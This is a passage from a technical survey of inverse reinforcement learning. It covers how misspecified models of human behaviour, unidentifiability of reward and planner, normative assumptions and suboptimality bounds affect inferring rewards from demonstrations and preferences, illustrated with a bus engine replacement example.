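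In this example, the error occurs only if the potential exceeds 46, more than seven times the largest true reward. With an assumed factor of 0.899, the potential would have to exceed 400. A learning method that favours small rewards would avoid such solutions. The error also disappears if the analyst plans the same commute with the same wrong factor, because both inferred rewards then favour the café. The risk is that the analyst will treat the numbers as the commuter's actual preferences or use them in another setting.

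Wrong beliefs about transitions cause a similar problem through next-state redistribution. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with slippery controls, where pressing right moves a player straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 3 for moving straight right, −3 for straight left and 0 for any other move. Another gives −3 for straight right, 3 for straight left, 3 for either rightward diagonal and −3 for either leftward diagonal. Under both, the average reward is 1 for pressing right, −1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing up or down.

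The player behaves the same way under both rewards. If the analyst wrongly believes that the controls work perfectly, the first reward seems to favour going right and the second going left. Skalse and Abate prove that if the analyst is wrong about the transitions at all, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. This holds for every behavioural model that redistribution leaves unchanged, which includes all three standard models and, they argue, almost any sensible alternative.

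All this depends on how freely the analyst can choose rewards. Suppose the analyst infers only the replacement cost, which is 0.50, from the choices of the Boltzmann-rational manager in the first section. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, the estimate is 0.48, and even an assumed factor of 0.8 gives 0.33. With only one number to infer, a small mistake about discounting has a small effect. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, but the analyst must then be sure that the true reward is among those left.

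### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure error in the model of the person by KL divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data from another. If actions are continuous, then for any assumed model and any finite dataset, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close to the assumed model as they like, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible value.

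In one illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a reward parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are better. The analyst sees one choice, 1, and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but people with θ near 0 are oddly attracted to a tiny interval around the observed choice. Shrinking the interval brings the analyst's model of the person closer to the true one but doesn't change the analyst's conclusion.

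Hong and colleagues concede that this person is contrived, because the bias affects exactly the actions that the analyst happened to record. The example shows that accurate predictions of behaviour don't guarantee accurate inferred rewards, but it isn't evidence that ordinary human biases have this effect.

They then prove a more encouraging result, which limits the expected error:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one.

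The average covers the states that the person visits, and the error is relative to what the analyst would have inferred from the same data with the correct model. The result has two conditions:

- Exactly one value of θ fits the data best under the correct model.
- Both the true and assumed policies are strongly log-concave, which means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c.

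The second condition rules out actions that become less likely as θ rises and then more likely again. Such actions can occur without any unusual psychology. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is optimal when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

Even when the conditions hold, the bound can be loose. Suppose θ is the difference in reward between two options and can be anything from −5 to 5. For a Boltzmann-rational chooser with β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. At a difference of 5, the curvature is 0.0066, so 2 / c is about 300. If the true difference is 1 and the person picks the better option 68 per cent of the time instead of the predicted 73 per cent, the analyst infers 0.75. The error is 0.25, but the theorem allows an error of up to 1.39.

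Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in three simulated grids, where they inferred the reward for reaching a goal from demonstrators who either underestimated their chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they inferred the position of the landing pad. For one test they collected demonstrations from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then trained a policy to imitate these people. As they gradually moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards that policy, the error in the inferred position shrank.

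This is reassuring about problems with one unknown number. It is weaker evidence about better models in general, because the assumed model moved directly towards the policy that stood in for the people. Researchers who add one more bias to a model can't be sure that they are bringing it closer to how people behave.

Skalse and Abate object that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret, and that squared error can be small even when two rewards imply opposite rankings. These objections limit where the bound applies but don't refute it. The two groups mostly answer different questions. Hong and colleagues' result is reassuring when the reward has a few parameters that the data can determine. Skalse and Abate's theorems are more worrying for flexible reward functions, such as large neural networks, which can represent many of the strange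 alternatives.

### Biased people can reveal more

Random mistakes can make a person's choices more informative than optimal ones, as the previous section explained. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that systematic biases often do the same, if the analyst knows the person's bias. They simulated biases by changing parts of the Bellman equation. An optimistic person, for instance, overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a myopic one plans only a few steps ahead.

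In 20 random decision problems with 64 possible rewards each, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting that made the reward easier to infer than rational behaviour did. With 30 recorded steps, a moderately strong optimism bias worked best.

In a simulated driving task, a driver could merge between two cars or overtake by leaving the road. The four possible rewards differed in how much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged under all four, so the demonstrations revealed almost nothing about the reward, with an information gain of 0.004 out of a possible 1.386. A driver who planned three steps ahead overtook when speed mattered enough, which revealed more about the reward, with an information gain of 0.696.

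The benefit depends on the analyst modelling the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues assumed Boltzmann-rational choice for biased demonstrators, the inferred reward could be less accurate than their initial guess. For example, a myopic person in a grid may go to a small reward nearby because a large one is too far away to notice. An analyst who assumes the person plans well becomes confident that the distant reward isn't much larger.

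Knowing the type of bias but not its strength often gave better results than assuming Boltzmann-rational choice, as did assuming the wrong kind of myopia for a myopic demonstrator. But all the demonstrators were simulated, and each had one known kind of bias. Real people have several biases at once, including some that nobody has yet described.

### Rating decisions instead of rewards

Comparisons raise the same problem, because the analyst has to assume what raters are judging. The usual model, partial return, applies the Bradley-Terry model to the summed reward of each segment (a short stretch of behaviour). Knox and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge the quality of the decisions. In their model, a segment's regret is the sum of V(s) − Q(s, a) over its steps, where each term is the expected return lost by not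 taking the best action. The log-odds of preferring a segment equal the other segment's regret minus its own.

The two models can predict opposite preferences for a single step. Suppose raters see one manager keep a high-mileage engine and another replace one. Keeping earns 0.2 and replacing earns −0.5, so under partial return only 33 per cent of raters would prefer replacing. But replacing has no regret and keeping has a regret of 0.23, so under the regret model 55.75 per cent would prefer replacing.

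Now suppose that 55.75 per cent of raters do prefer replacing, and an analyst knows everything except the replacement cost. Under the regret model, the analyst infers the true cost of 0.50. Under partial return, the reward for replacing must exceed the reward for keeping by 0.23, so the analyst infers from the same answers that replacing an engine earns 0.43 instead of costing anything.

On the usual route this mistake is harmless, because the best policy is the same with either figure. But suppose the company is about to scrap the bus, so only one period remains. Keeping the old engine is then best under the true rewards, but the partial-return estimate makes buying a new one look better. The analyst has mistaken the long-term advantage of replacing the engine for an immediate reward, and that advantage disappears when there are no later periods.

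*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the confusion between advantage and reward. In its example, two segments each have a partial return of −2, but one has a regret of 4 and seems plainly worse. The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each segment equally often, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the one with better decisions.

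In Knox and colleagues' 2022 tests with human raters, the regret model described preferences better than partial return did and led to better learned rewards. Raters' preferences also reflected how much a segment improved or worsened the situation, which partial return doesn't fully capture. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites these findings as evidence against partial return, but notes that partial return remains attractive because it is simpler to use. A later section covers that paper's tests of whether researchers can influence raters to fit a chosen model.

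These findings are good evidence that partial return is misspecified, but weaker evidence that regret is the right replacement. The regret model is another exact formula, and it assumes that raters can tell how good the best available action would have been. A rater who doesn't know that a worn engine will keep performing badly could easily misjudge the decision to replace it.

The choice between partial return and regret matters less for whole answers from a language model. The two models make identical predictions when both segments start in the same state, run to the end and contain only actions with deterministic effects. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, because each word is added to the text so far. Excerpts from a longer task generally don't, since they can stop before a decision's consequences appear.

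## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal a reward

Without some further assumption, an analyst can't learn both the reward and a model of the human from the same behaviour, however much of it the analyst records. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. So even if every ready-made model of the human is wrong, the analyst can't replace it with one learned from behaviour alone.

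A person can be modelled as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), and a pair is compatible with the behaviour if it produces exactly that policy. In earlier sections, the analyst assumed a planner and solved for the reward. When both are unknown, different pairs can produce the same policy, just as different pairs of numbers can multiply to 12.

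Their first theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

### Four explanations of one habit

The engine manager keeps low-mileage engines and replaces high-mileage ones. Each row below explains this habit perfectly. The last column shows the return that a machine maximising that row's reward would get under the true rewards, starting from a low-mileage engine.

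| Planner | Reward function | What the machine does | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected return | The true rewards | Keeps low-mileage engines, replaces high-mileage ones | 5.34 |
| Follows the habit whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything | Between −5 and 5.34 |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the manager does, 0 for anything else | Copies the manager | 5.34 |
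| Minimises expected return | The true rewards with their signs reversed | Replaces the engine every period | −5 |

In the last row, the manager loves buying engines, hates running buses and always chooses the action that serves these preferences worst. A machine that maximised this reward to help the manager would do the most damage possible. A machine that maximised the reward for following the habit would copy the manager's habit even if it were a bad one. This problem doesn't show here because this manager is optimal.

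Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a machine could do. For any policy, the regrets under the true rewards and under the reversed rewards add up to the gap between the best and worst policies. That gap is 10.34 here, so at least one of the two regrets must be 5.17 or more. Never replacing an engine, for example, has a regret of 1.89 under the true rewards and 8.45 under the reversed ones. In general, for any policy there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. This result describes the worst case and gives the reversed rewards as much weight as the true ones.

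### Watching the person in every environment

Observing the manager in more environments doesn't narrow the set of rewards here, although it can when the analyst knows how the person plans. Suppose the analyst also watches the manager on rougher routes, with more expensive engines and in the last week before a bus is scrapped. In each of these settings, minimising the reversed return picks the same action as maximising the true return, because negating the returns reverses their order. The planner that ignores its reward outputs, by definition, whatever the manager does in the new setting, and the reward for following the habit extends to that setting in the same way. Interviewing the manager doesn't help either, because each answer is another action that the planner must account for.

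Observing behaviour in more environments does help to separate less contrived explanations. Suppose a manager never replaces an engine. The manager could be a greedy planner with the true replacement cost of 0.5 or a far-sighted planner with a cost of 2. A machine should replace high-mileage engines for the first manager and leave them alone for the second. If one period remains and keeping a worn engine would earn −1, the greedy manager pays 0.5 to replace it, while the far-sighted manager keeps it. This choice separates the two explanations, but only because the analyst had already assumed that the manager follows one of two fixed planning rules.

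### Preferring the simplest explanation

A planner that ignores its reward looks like a cheat, and scientists usually dismiss such explanations with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this rule doesn't reliably select the true pair. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. The argument has four steps:

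1. From any compatible pair, a short instruction recovers the policy: apply the planner to the reward.
2. From the policy, another short instruction builds the planner that ignores its reward, or the reward for following the habit.
3. Each of these contrived pairs is therefore almost as simple as any compatible pair can be: K(contrived pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c, where c is the length of the extra instructions.
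4. From the true pair, a short instruction reverses the sign of the reward and makes the planner minimise, so this reversed pair is about as complex as the true one.

The result depends on using a programming language in which these instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a language "reasonable". Somebody could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the true pair, but they would need to know the true pair already.

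Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the contrived pairs in the table, but an analyst could get around this requirement by using the planner that ignores its reward in some situations and the greedy planner in the rest.

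These proofs show that the contrived pairs are nearly as simple as possible. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true pair is substantially more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. The true pair has to specify how biased each decision is, and biases are complicated. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner that ignores its reward needs no such detail, because no action is a mistake when every reward is zero. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes contradict their own earlier answers, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to separate preferences from errors.

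The conjecture is open to doubt. Human behaviour is very complicated, so the true pair could be complicated too and still be the shortest program that generates it. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer, which may be enough to distinguish them. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference would make the true pair about 1,000 times as probable. The informal arguments also seem to prove too much, because they would apply equally to physics, where one could replace the laws with a single law that lists everything that ever happens. But physicists can test a proposed law by predicting the results of new experiments, whereas a wrong division between planner and reward can predict every future action correctly.

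The reversed pair is much harder to dismiss. An instruction to pick the smallest value is as long as one to pick the largest, and flipping the signs in a table of rewards doesn't lengthen it. Simplicity therefore gives no reason to prefer the true rewards to their opposite, and choosing the opposite leads to the largest possible regret.

### Normative assumptions

An analyst choosing between explanations that predict the same behaviour needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a claim about the planner or the reward that observing behaviour cannot establish. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can settle what ought to be.

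| Normative assumption | Explanations it excludes |
|---|---|
| People don't systematically work against their own goals | Planners that minimise the return |
| The person's planner would do nearly as well as possible with any reward | Planners that minimise the return, ignore the reward or look only one step ahead |
| Chess players want to win | Planners that, given a reward for winning, would not play the players' moves |
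| A choice that someone sincerely regrets was a mistake | Those in which the regretted choice was best for the person's goals |
| An irrelevant number doesn't change what chocolate is worth to someone | Those in which people value chocolate more after seeing a large number |

If the second assumption required only that people do well by their own reward, it would not exclude the planner that ignores an all-zero reward, because that planner loses nothing. It also would not exclude the greedy planner with a reward for following the habit, because that planner always earns the maximum reward. Even the stronger wording allows some odd explanations, such as a fully competent planner whose reward is for following the habit. A suboptimality bound, the subject of the next section, is also a normative assumption and leaves a set of possible rewards for the same reason.

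People constantly make assumptions like these about each other. The essay *Normative assumptions* observes that almost everyone regards anchoring as a bias and almost nobody regards it as a human value, although behaviour alone doesn't settle the matter. Anchored behaviour looks much like behaviour that expresses a taste. One shopper pays £3 instead of £1 for a chocolate bar because it contains nuts, and another pays the extra £2 after hearing a large number. Both prices depend on a detail of the situation, and only a judgement about which details ought to matter makes the second a mistake and not the first.

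*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers whether a few labelled examples of biases and preferences would be enough for an algorithm to learn the rest. In the optimistic scenario, the algorithm learns from the labels what a preference is, and can then learn the rest from psychology papers, fiction and Wikipedia. Without the labels, these texts are only more behaviour, and an algorithm could treat their writers as perfectly rational people who write whatever suits their purposes, much as a sensible listener treats a dishonest politician's speech. In the pessimistic scenario, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases, so the algorithm makes large errors as soon as it goes beyond the labelled cases.

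Language models can now identify anchoring as a bias, which gives some support to the optimistic scenario in familiar cases. But they learned this from people who had already made the judgement, so their ability is not evidence that biases can be distinguished from preferences using choices alone.

### Listing the biases in advance

One way to supply normative assumptions is to specify the biases a person might have and infer from the data which ones they do have. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Its model includes both naive people, who discount hyperbolically without realising it, and sophisticated people, who foresee their own changes of mind. It infers the person's preferences, beliefs and biases together.

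In one example, somebody looking for lunch goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the café trip, they take a long detour that avoids passing a doughnut shop. A model that does not allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation.

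When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54 per cent also inferred a preference for the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that a majority did. The test does show that counting choices is a poor guide to how people judge preferences, since a count would have favoured doughnuts two to one. But it measures agreement with human judges, who bring their own normative assumptions, and it can't show that those assumptions are correct. The model also excludes people who work against their own goals, because every planner on its list favours options of higher value.

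### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and combined this with one of two further assumptions:

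- The analyst knows the reward in some tasks. The network first learns how the person plans in those tasks, and the analyst then uses it to infer rewards in the others.
- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal planners, and then adjusts its planning and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on 12 simulated demonstrators in random 14-by-14 grids. Some were optimal and others were short-sighted, discounted future rewards hyperbolically or misjudged risks, and half of them also made random errors. Each method received 8,000 demonstrations, and the method with known rewards used 7,000 of them to learn the planner. The researchers then planned optimally for each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the plan collected.

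| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal planner | 67.0% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Planner learned by starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Planner and reward learned together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. For an optimal demonstrator, learning from scratch predicted 72.4 per cent of actions in new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the method that started near optimal, yet it recovered almost nothing about the demonstrator's reward.

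Learning the planner worked better than assuming a wrong one, but the neural network was a crude planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact near-optimal planner, the reward inferred from an optimal demonstrator scored 98.1 per cent of the maximum, compared with 86.9 per cent for the method with known rewards. The exact planner also did better on every biased demonstrator that made no random errors, even though it ignored the bias. It failed badly on some noisy demonstrators, scoring only 8.7 per cent on the Boltzmann-rational one.

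Better networks might well close this gap, since it came from the limits of 2019 technology. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is a more lasting problem. Shah and colleagues call it strong because people have rules of thumb for particular activities. For example, a person's chess games may reveal little about how they plan for retirement.

### Unlimited data and computing power

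Paul Christiano described an idealised version of the problem in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. An analyst with unlimited computing power has a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, even for a person making simple choices in a toy world.

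Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfect prediction of human behaviour only lets a machine imitate the human, mistakes included. To do better than the human, the machine also needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair", and he doubts that it would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doesn't think they work for designing a city or running a company.

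*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* argues that avoiding the problem by settling for imitation would give up too much. A chess program trained only on human games might become slightly better than the best players by combining their strengths, but it would need something like a reward to maximise before it could invent entirely new strategies.

Christiano's table doesn't record what happens inside the person's head, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider what that information might add. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that beats almost anything he could hold, but he is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of the probabilities, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she had judged Bob's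 hand from the cards or from his behaviour.

Evidence about how people think could narrow the possibilities further than behaviour does, because it could distinguish two explanations that fit the same action. But to use this evidence, the analyst has to know that a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability. The same difficulty arises with a brain, which has no labels.

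### How little can an analyst assume?

An analyst can exclude reversed rewards, the most dangerous alternative, by assuming that people don't systematically work against their own goals. This doesn't require knowing the exact formula for human error.

An analyst can also assume that the person improves over time, rather than that they are competent from the start. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes assumptions of this kind. In one version, the person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time, and in another, their behaviour converges to a Boltzmann-rational policy. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward in these settings, and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. The next question is how much a person's choices reveal when the analyst assumes only a limit on how far the person falls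 short of optimal behaviour.

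## Demonstrations from people known only to be roughly competent

Under a suboptimality bound, the demonstrator's expected return is within ε (t in the first section's table) of the best possible. The demonstrator may make any kind of mistake, in any pattern, as long as the mistakes lower expected return by no more than ε in total. An analyst can therefore learn from a demonstrator without knowing whether that person is short-sighted, forgetful or stuck in a habit.

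### Three actions and one inequality

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between actions A, B and C, and no choice affects later ones. Scale the rewards so that the best action earns 1 and none earns less than 0. The person picks A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, never picks C, and falls short of the best by at most 0.1. Then

0.7 r(A) + 0.3 r(B) ≥ 0.9.

If A is best, r(A) is 1, so r(B) must be at least 0.2 / 0.3 = 2/3. If B is best, r(A) must be at least 0.6 / 0.7 = 6/7. The minimum is higher for A because the person picks A more often, so a low r(A) would reduce their average reward more.

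C may still be the best option, since rewards of 0.9 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C satisfy the inequality. The person may never have tried C. An analyst who assumed Boltzmann-rational choice would conclude that C was far worse than A and B because the person never chose it. The bound alone allows r(C) to be anything from 0 to 1.

This conclusion depends on the scale of the rewards, because a bound of 0.1 means little until the analyst decides how far apart the best and worst rewards are. If the analyst also knew that the worst action earned exactly 0, that action would have to be C, since A and B both earn much more.

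If a second person always picks C, and the analyst knows that this person falls short of the best option by at least 0.3, then r(C) is at most 0.7 and C can't be best. An employer, for example, might well know that a beginner's work is clearly substandard without being able to say what good work would look like.

Knowing that somebody does badly makes the calculation harder, though. Suppose a person picks A and B equally often and falls short of the best expected reward by between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference between r(A) and r(B) must then be between 0.2 and 0.6, but either action could be the better one. The feasible set therefore has two separate pieces, and a reward halfway between them, with A and B equal, is ruled out. The analyst has to examine each candidate for the best policy separately. A proof in *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) contains a split of the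 same kind.

Without the person who does badly, a reward of 1 for all three actions would also have been possible. Nobody can fall short when every action is equally good, so an upper limit on people's shortfalls can never rule out a constant reward.

For the same reason, it is hard to notice when ε is too small. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. The person who picks B 30 per cent of the time falls short by 0.15 on average, so an analyst who assumes a limit of 0.1 excludes the true rewards and overestimates B. No data can rule out the analyst's assumption, because a constant reward fits any behaviour. Even with ε = 0, the analyst would simply conclude that A and B were equally good.

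### The linear program

When actions affect later states, the analyst needs to know how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure records this, giving less weight to later periods:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in state s and taking action a in period t).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. If the engine manager from earlier sections starts with a low-mileage engine, the occupancy is 0.690 for keeping low-mileage engines and 0.310 for replacing high-mileage ones. Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding gives 0.690 × 1 − 0.310 × 0.5 = 0.534, which is the manager's return of 5.34 multiplied by (1 − γ). On this scale, a bound of 0.1 allows the manager to lose up to 1 unit of return.

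For a fixed policy, the return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The best possible return is harder to handle because it is a maximum over all policies. The analyst could write one inequality for each policy, but even a problem with 20 states and five actions per state has about 95 trillion deterministic policies.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid the maximum by using linear-programming duality. Choose a number v(s) for each state such that

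v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), for every state s and action a.

Any such v is at least as large as the true value V in every state, because no action can bring in more than v allows for. The smallest v that satisfies the inequalities is V itself. So the demonstrator is within ε of the best exactly when some v satisfies these inequalities and also

(1 − γ) v(s₀) − Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ ε,

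where s₀ is the starting state. If such a v exists, the best return is no higher than v(s₀), so the shortfall is at most ε. If the demonstrator really is within ε, setting v = V satisfies everything.

Both r and v are unknown, but they are only multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear program. Solving it gives the largest or smallest possible value of any reward, or the largest possible difference in return between two policies. Each extra demonstrator adds one inequality with the same v, because V depends on the reward and not on who is acting.

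In the engine problem, suppose the analyst knows everything except the replacement cost c, and allows the manager a shortfall of 0.1. The program looks for the largest c that satisfies

0.1 v(low) − (0.690 − 0.310c) ≤ 0.1

together with the four inequalities for v. The answer is 1.43, with v(low) = 3.45 and v(high) = 2, which matches the figure in the first section. These two values are exactly what the manager would get by never replacing an engine, the best policy at that cost.

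### Adding weaker demonstrators to an expert

The modern version of this approach began in 2021, when Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues proposed estimating the whole feasible set instead of selecting one reward from it. They assumed an optimal expert, as Ng and Russell had, but described the set more directly. In the form given by Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, a reward is feasible exactly when

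r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a),

for some V and some penalties ζ that are zero for the actions the expert takes and at least zero for all others. The terms in V are the shaping that earlier sections described. The penalty is how much worse an action is than what the expert does. The expert's behaviour puts no limit on these penalties.

Poiani and colleagues narrow the set of possible reward functions by adding less skilled demonstrators. Their example is a racing team with records of professionals, test drivers and trainees. For each weaker driver, the analyst knows that the driver's return from any state is at most ξ below the expert's. The discounted sum of the penalties for the driver's mistakes therefore can't exceed ξ, so a fairly good driver's mistakes can't be very serious.

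In the engine problem, an optimal manager's behaviour shows only that the replacement cost c is between −1 and 1.11. Suppose we also observe a trainee who never replaces an engine and whose return from any state is at most 2.5 units below the optimal manager's. Starting from a high-mileage engine, the trainee gets 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the optimal manager gets at most 4.5. The optimal manager's return from that state is (0.9 − 0.55c) / 0.145, so c must be at least 0.45. If replacement cost any less, the trainee would lose more than 2.5 units by never doing it. The range shrinks to between 0.45 and 1.11, which contains the true cost of 0.50.

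A trainee who copied the expert would add no information about the reward, and neither would one whose performance was only very loosely bounded. The most informative trainees behave very differently from the expert but perform nearly as well. Poiani and colleagues also prove that the smaller set of rewards compatible with both the expert and the trainees is statistically harder to estimate than the set compatible with the expert alone.

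### Doing without the expert

Kim and colleagues assume that each demonstrator k falls short of optimal performance by at most εₖ, without requiring any demonstrator to be optimal. The feasible set contains the rewards under which every demonstrator meets their bound. Adding a demonstrator shrinks this set exactly when, under some reward in it, the new demonstrator falls short by more than their bound; otherwise the set is unchanged.

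A simpler test is sufficient but not necessary. It uses a reward function that gives the same value to each of the n state-action pairs already seen and zero to all others, with the values adding up to 1. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so it is in the set. A newcomer who spends a share α of the time on new pairs loses α / n. If the newcomer's bound is smaller than α / n, this reward is ruled out. With 100 pairs already seen and half the newcomer's time spent on new ones, the bound would have to be below 0.005. That is less strict than it sounds, because each pair already seen has a reward of only 0.01.

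A smaller set of remaining rewards doesn't necessarily make the best action clearer. In the three-action example, if the person who always picks C fell short by at most 0.1 instead of being incompetent, r(C) would be at least 0.9. The analyst would then learn that all three actions are good but not which is best. As more ways of acting count as competent, the remaining rewards get closer to constant across actions.

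Kim and colleagues measure what is left with a gap. They take the truly optimal policy, calculate its shortfall under each reward in the set, and report the largest. Both of their guarantees assume that no εₖ is too small. One of them is

gap ≤ ‖d − d*‖ + ε,

where d* is the optimal occupancy measure, d and ε belong to any demonstrator or weighted average of demonstrators, and ‖d − d*‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between the entries. If A is truly best in the three-action example, the person who picks A 70 per cent of the time gives a limit of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. The real gap is 1/7, or 0.14, since A earns at least 6/7 under every remaining reward. The guarantee is loose here, but it does show that near-optimal demonstrators with tight bounds leave only rewards that approve of the optimal policy.

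Their other guarantee is more ambitious because it is meant to work when nobody is near-optimal. For example, suppose three tasks come up equally often. The analyst knows that each has a right method, which earns 1, and a wrong method, which earns 0, but not which is which, so there are eight possible reward functions. The table compares three workers who each get a different task wrong with three who each get only one task right. In both cases the analyst knows only an upper limit on each worker's shortfall, which happens to equal the true shortfall.

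| Possible reward function | Largest shortfall, workers right on two tasks (bound 0.33) | Largest shortfall, workers right on one task (bound 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.33, possible | 0.67, possible |
| One task reversed | 0.67, excluded | 1, excluded |
| Two tasks reversed | 1, excluded | 0.67, possible |
| All tasks reversed | 0.67, excluded | 0.33, possible |

If each worker does two of the three tasks correctly, their demonstrations identify the truth exactly. If each does only one correctly, five of the eight possibilities remain, including the complete reversal of the truth. In both groups, every task is done correctly by at least one worker, so this coverage alone isn't enough to identify the truth.

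The guarantee itself says that the gap is at most δ if the demonstrators can expose every bad reward, meaning every reward under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. For each bad reward, there must be a demonstrator k and a reference reward that approves of the optimal policy, such that:

- under the reference reward, demonstrator k's shortfall is within δ of the limit εₖ, and
- switching to the bad reward increases the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k.

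The demonstrator's shortfall under the bad reward is then more than δ, plus an increase in the lead, plus at least εₖ − δ. The total is more than εₖ, which rules out the bad reward.

Kim and colleagues overstate this result when they say it requires only sufficient coverage and no near-optimal demonstrator. Consider a reward that is constant except for a small bonus on an action the truly optimal policy never takes, with the bonus set so that pursuing the action would gain the smallest of the εₖ. No demonstrator falls short by more than that amount under this reward, so it stays in the set, but the truly optimal policy falls short by the full amount. The gap therefore can't go below the smallest εₖ, however many demonstrators there are, provided that bound is tight enough to matter. The example of the three workers seems to avoid this limit only because the analyst knew that every task had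 exactly 1 at stake.

A gap of zero would also mean less than it appears to. The optimal policy would maximise every remaining reward, but these can include a constant reward, which every policy maximises. Kim and colleagues suggest excluding the constant reward by adding comparisons between demonstrators. If the analyst knows that one demonstrator does better than another by at least some margin, adding this constraint keeps the problem linear. For example, if the person who mixes A and B beats the one who always picks C by at least 0.2, then r(C) is at most 0.8 and C can't be best.

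### Bounds against likelihoods

Methods that fit a probability model to all the demonstrations can be misled by many bad demonstrators. Kim and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions. Suppose A is better, one good demonstrator picks it 90 per cent of the time, and several bad ones always pick B. If the bound on the bad demonstrators' shortfall is 1, which it can't exceed anyway, their choices have no effect on the feasible set. If the bound on the good demonstrator's shortfall is 0.1, B can be better than A by at most 0.11. But a maximum-causal-entropy model with β = 10 for the good demonstrator and β = 1 for the others will assign B the higher reward once there are nine bad demonstrators.

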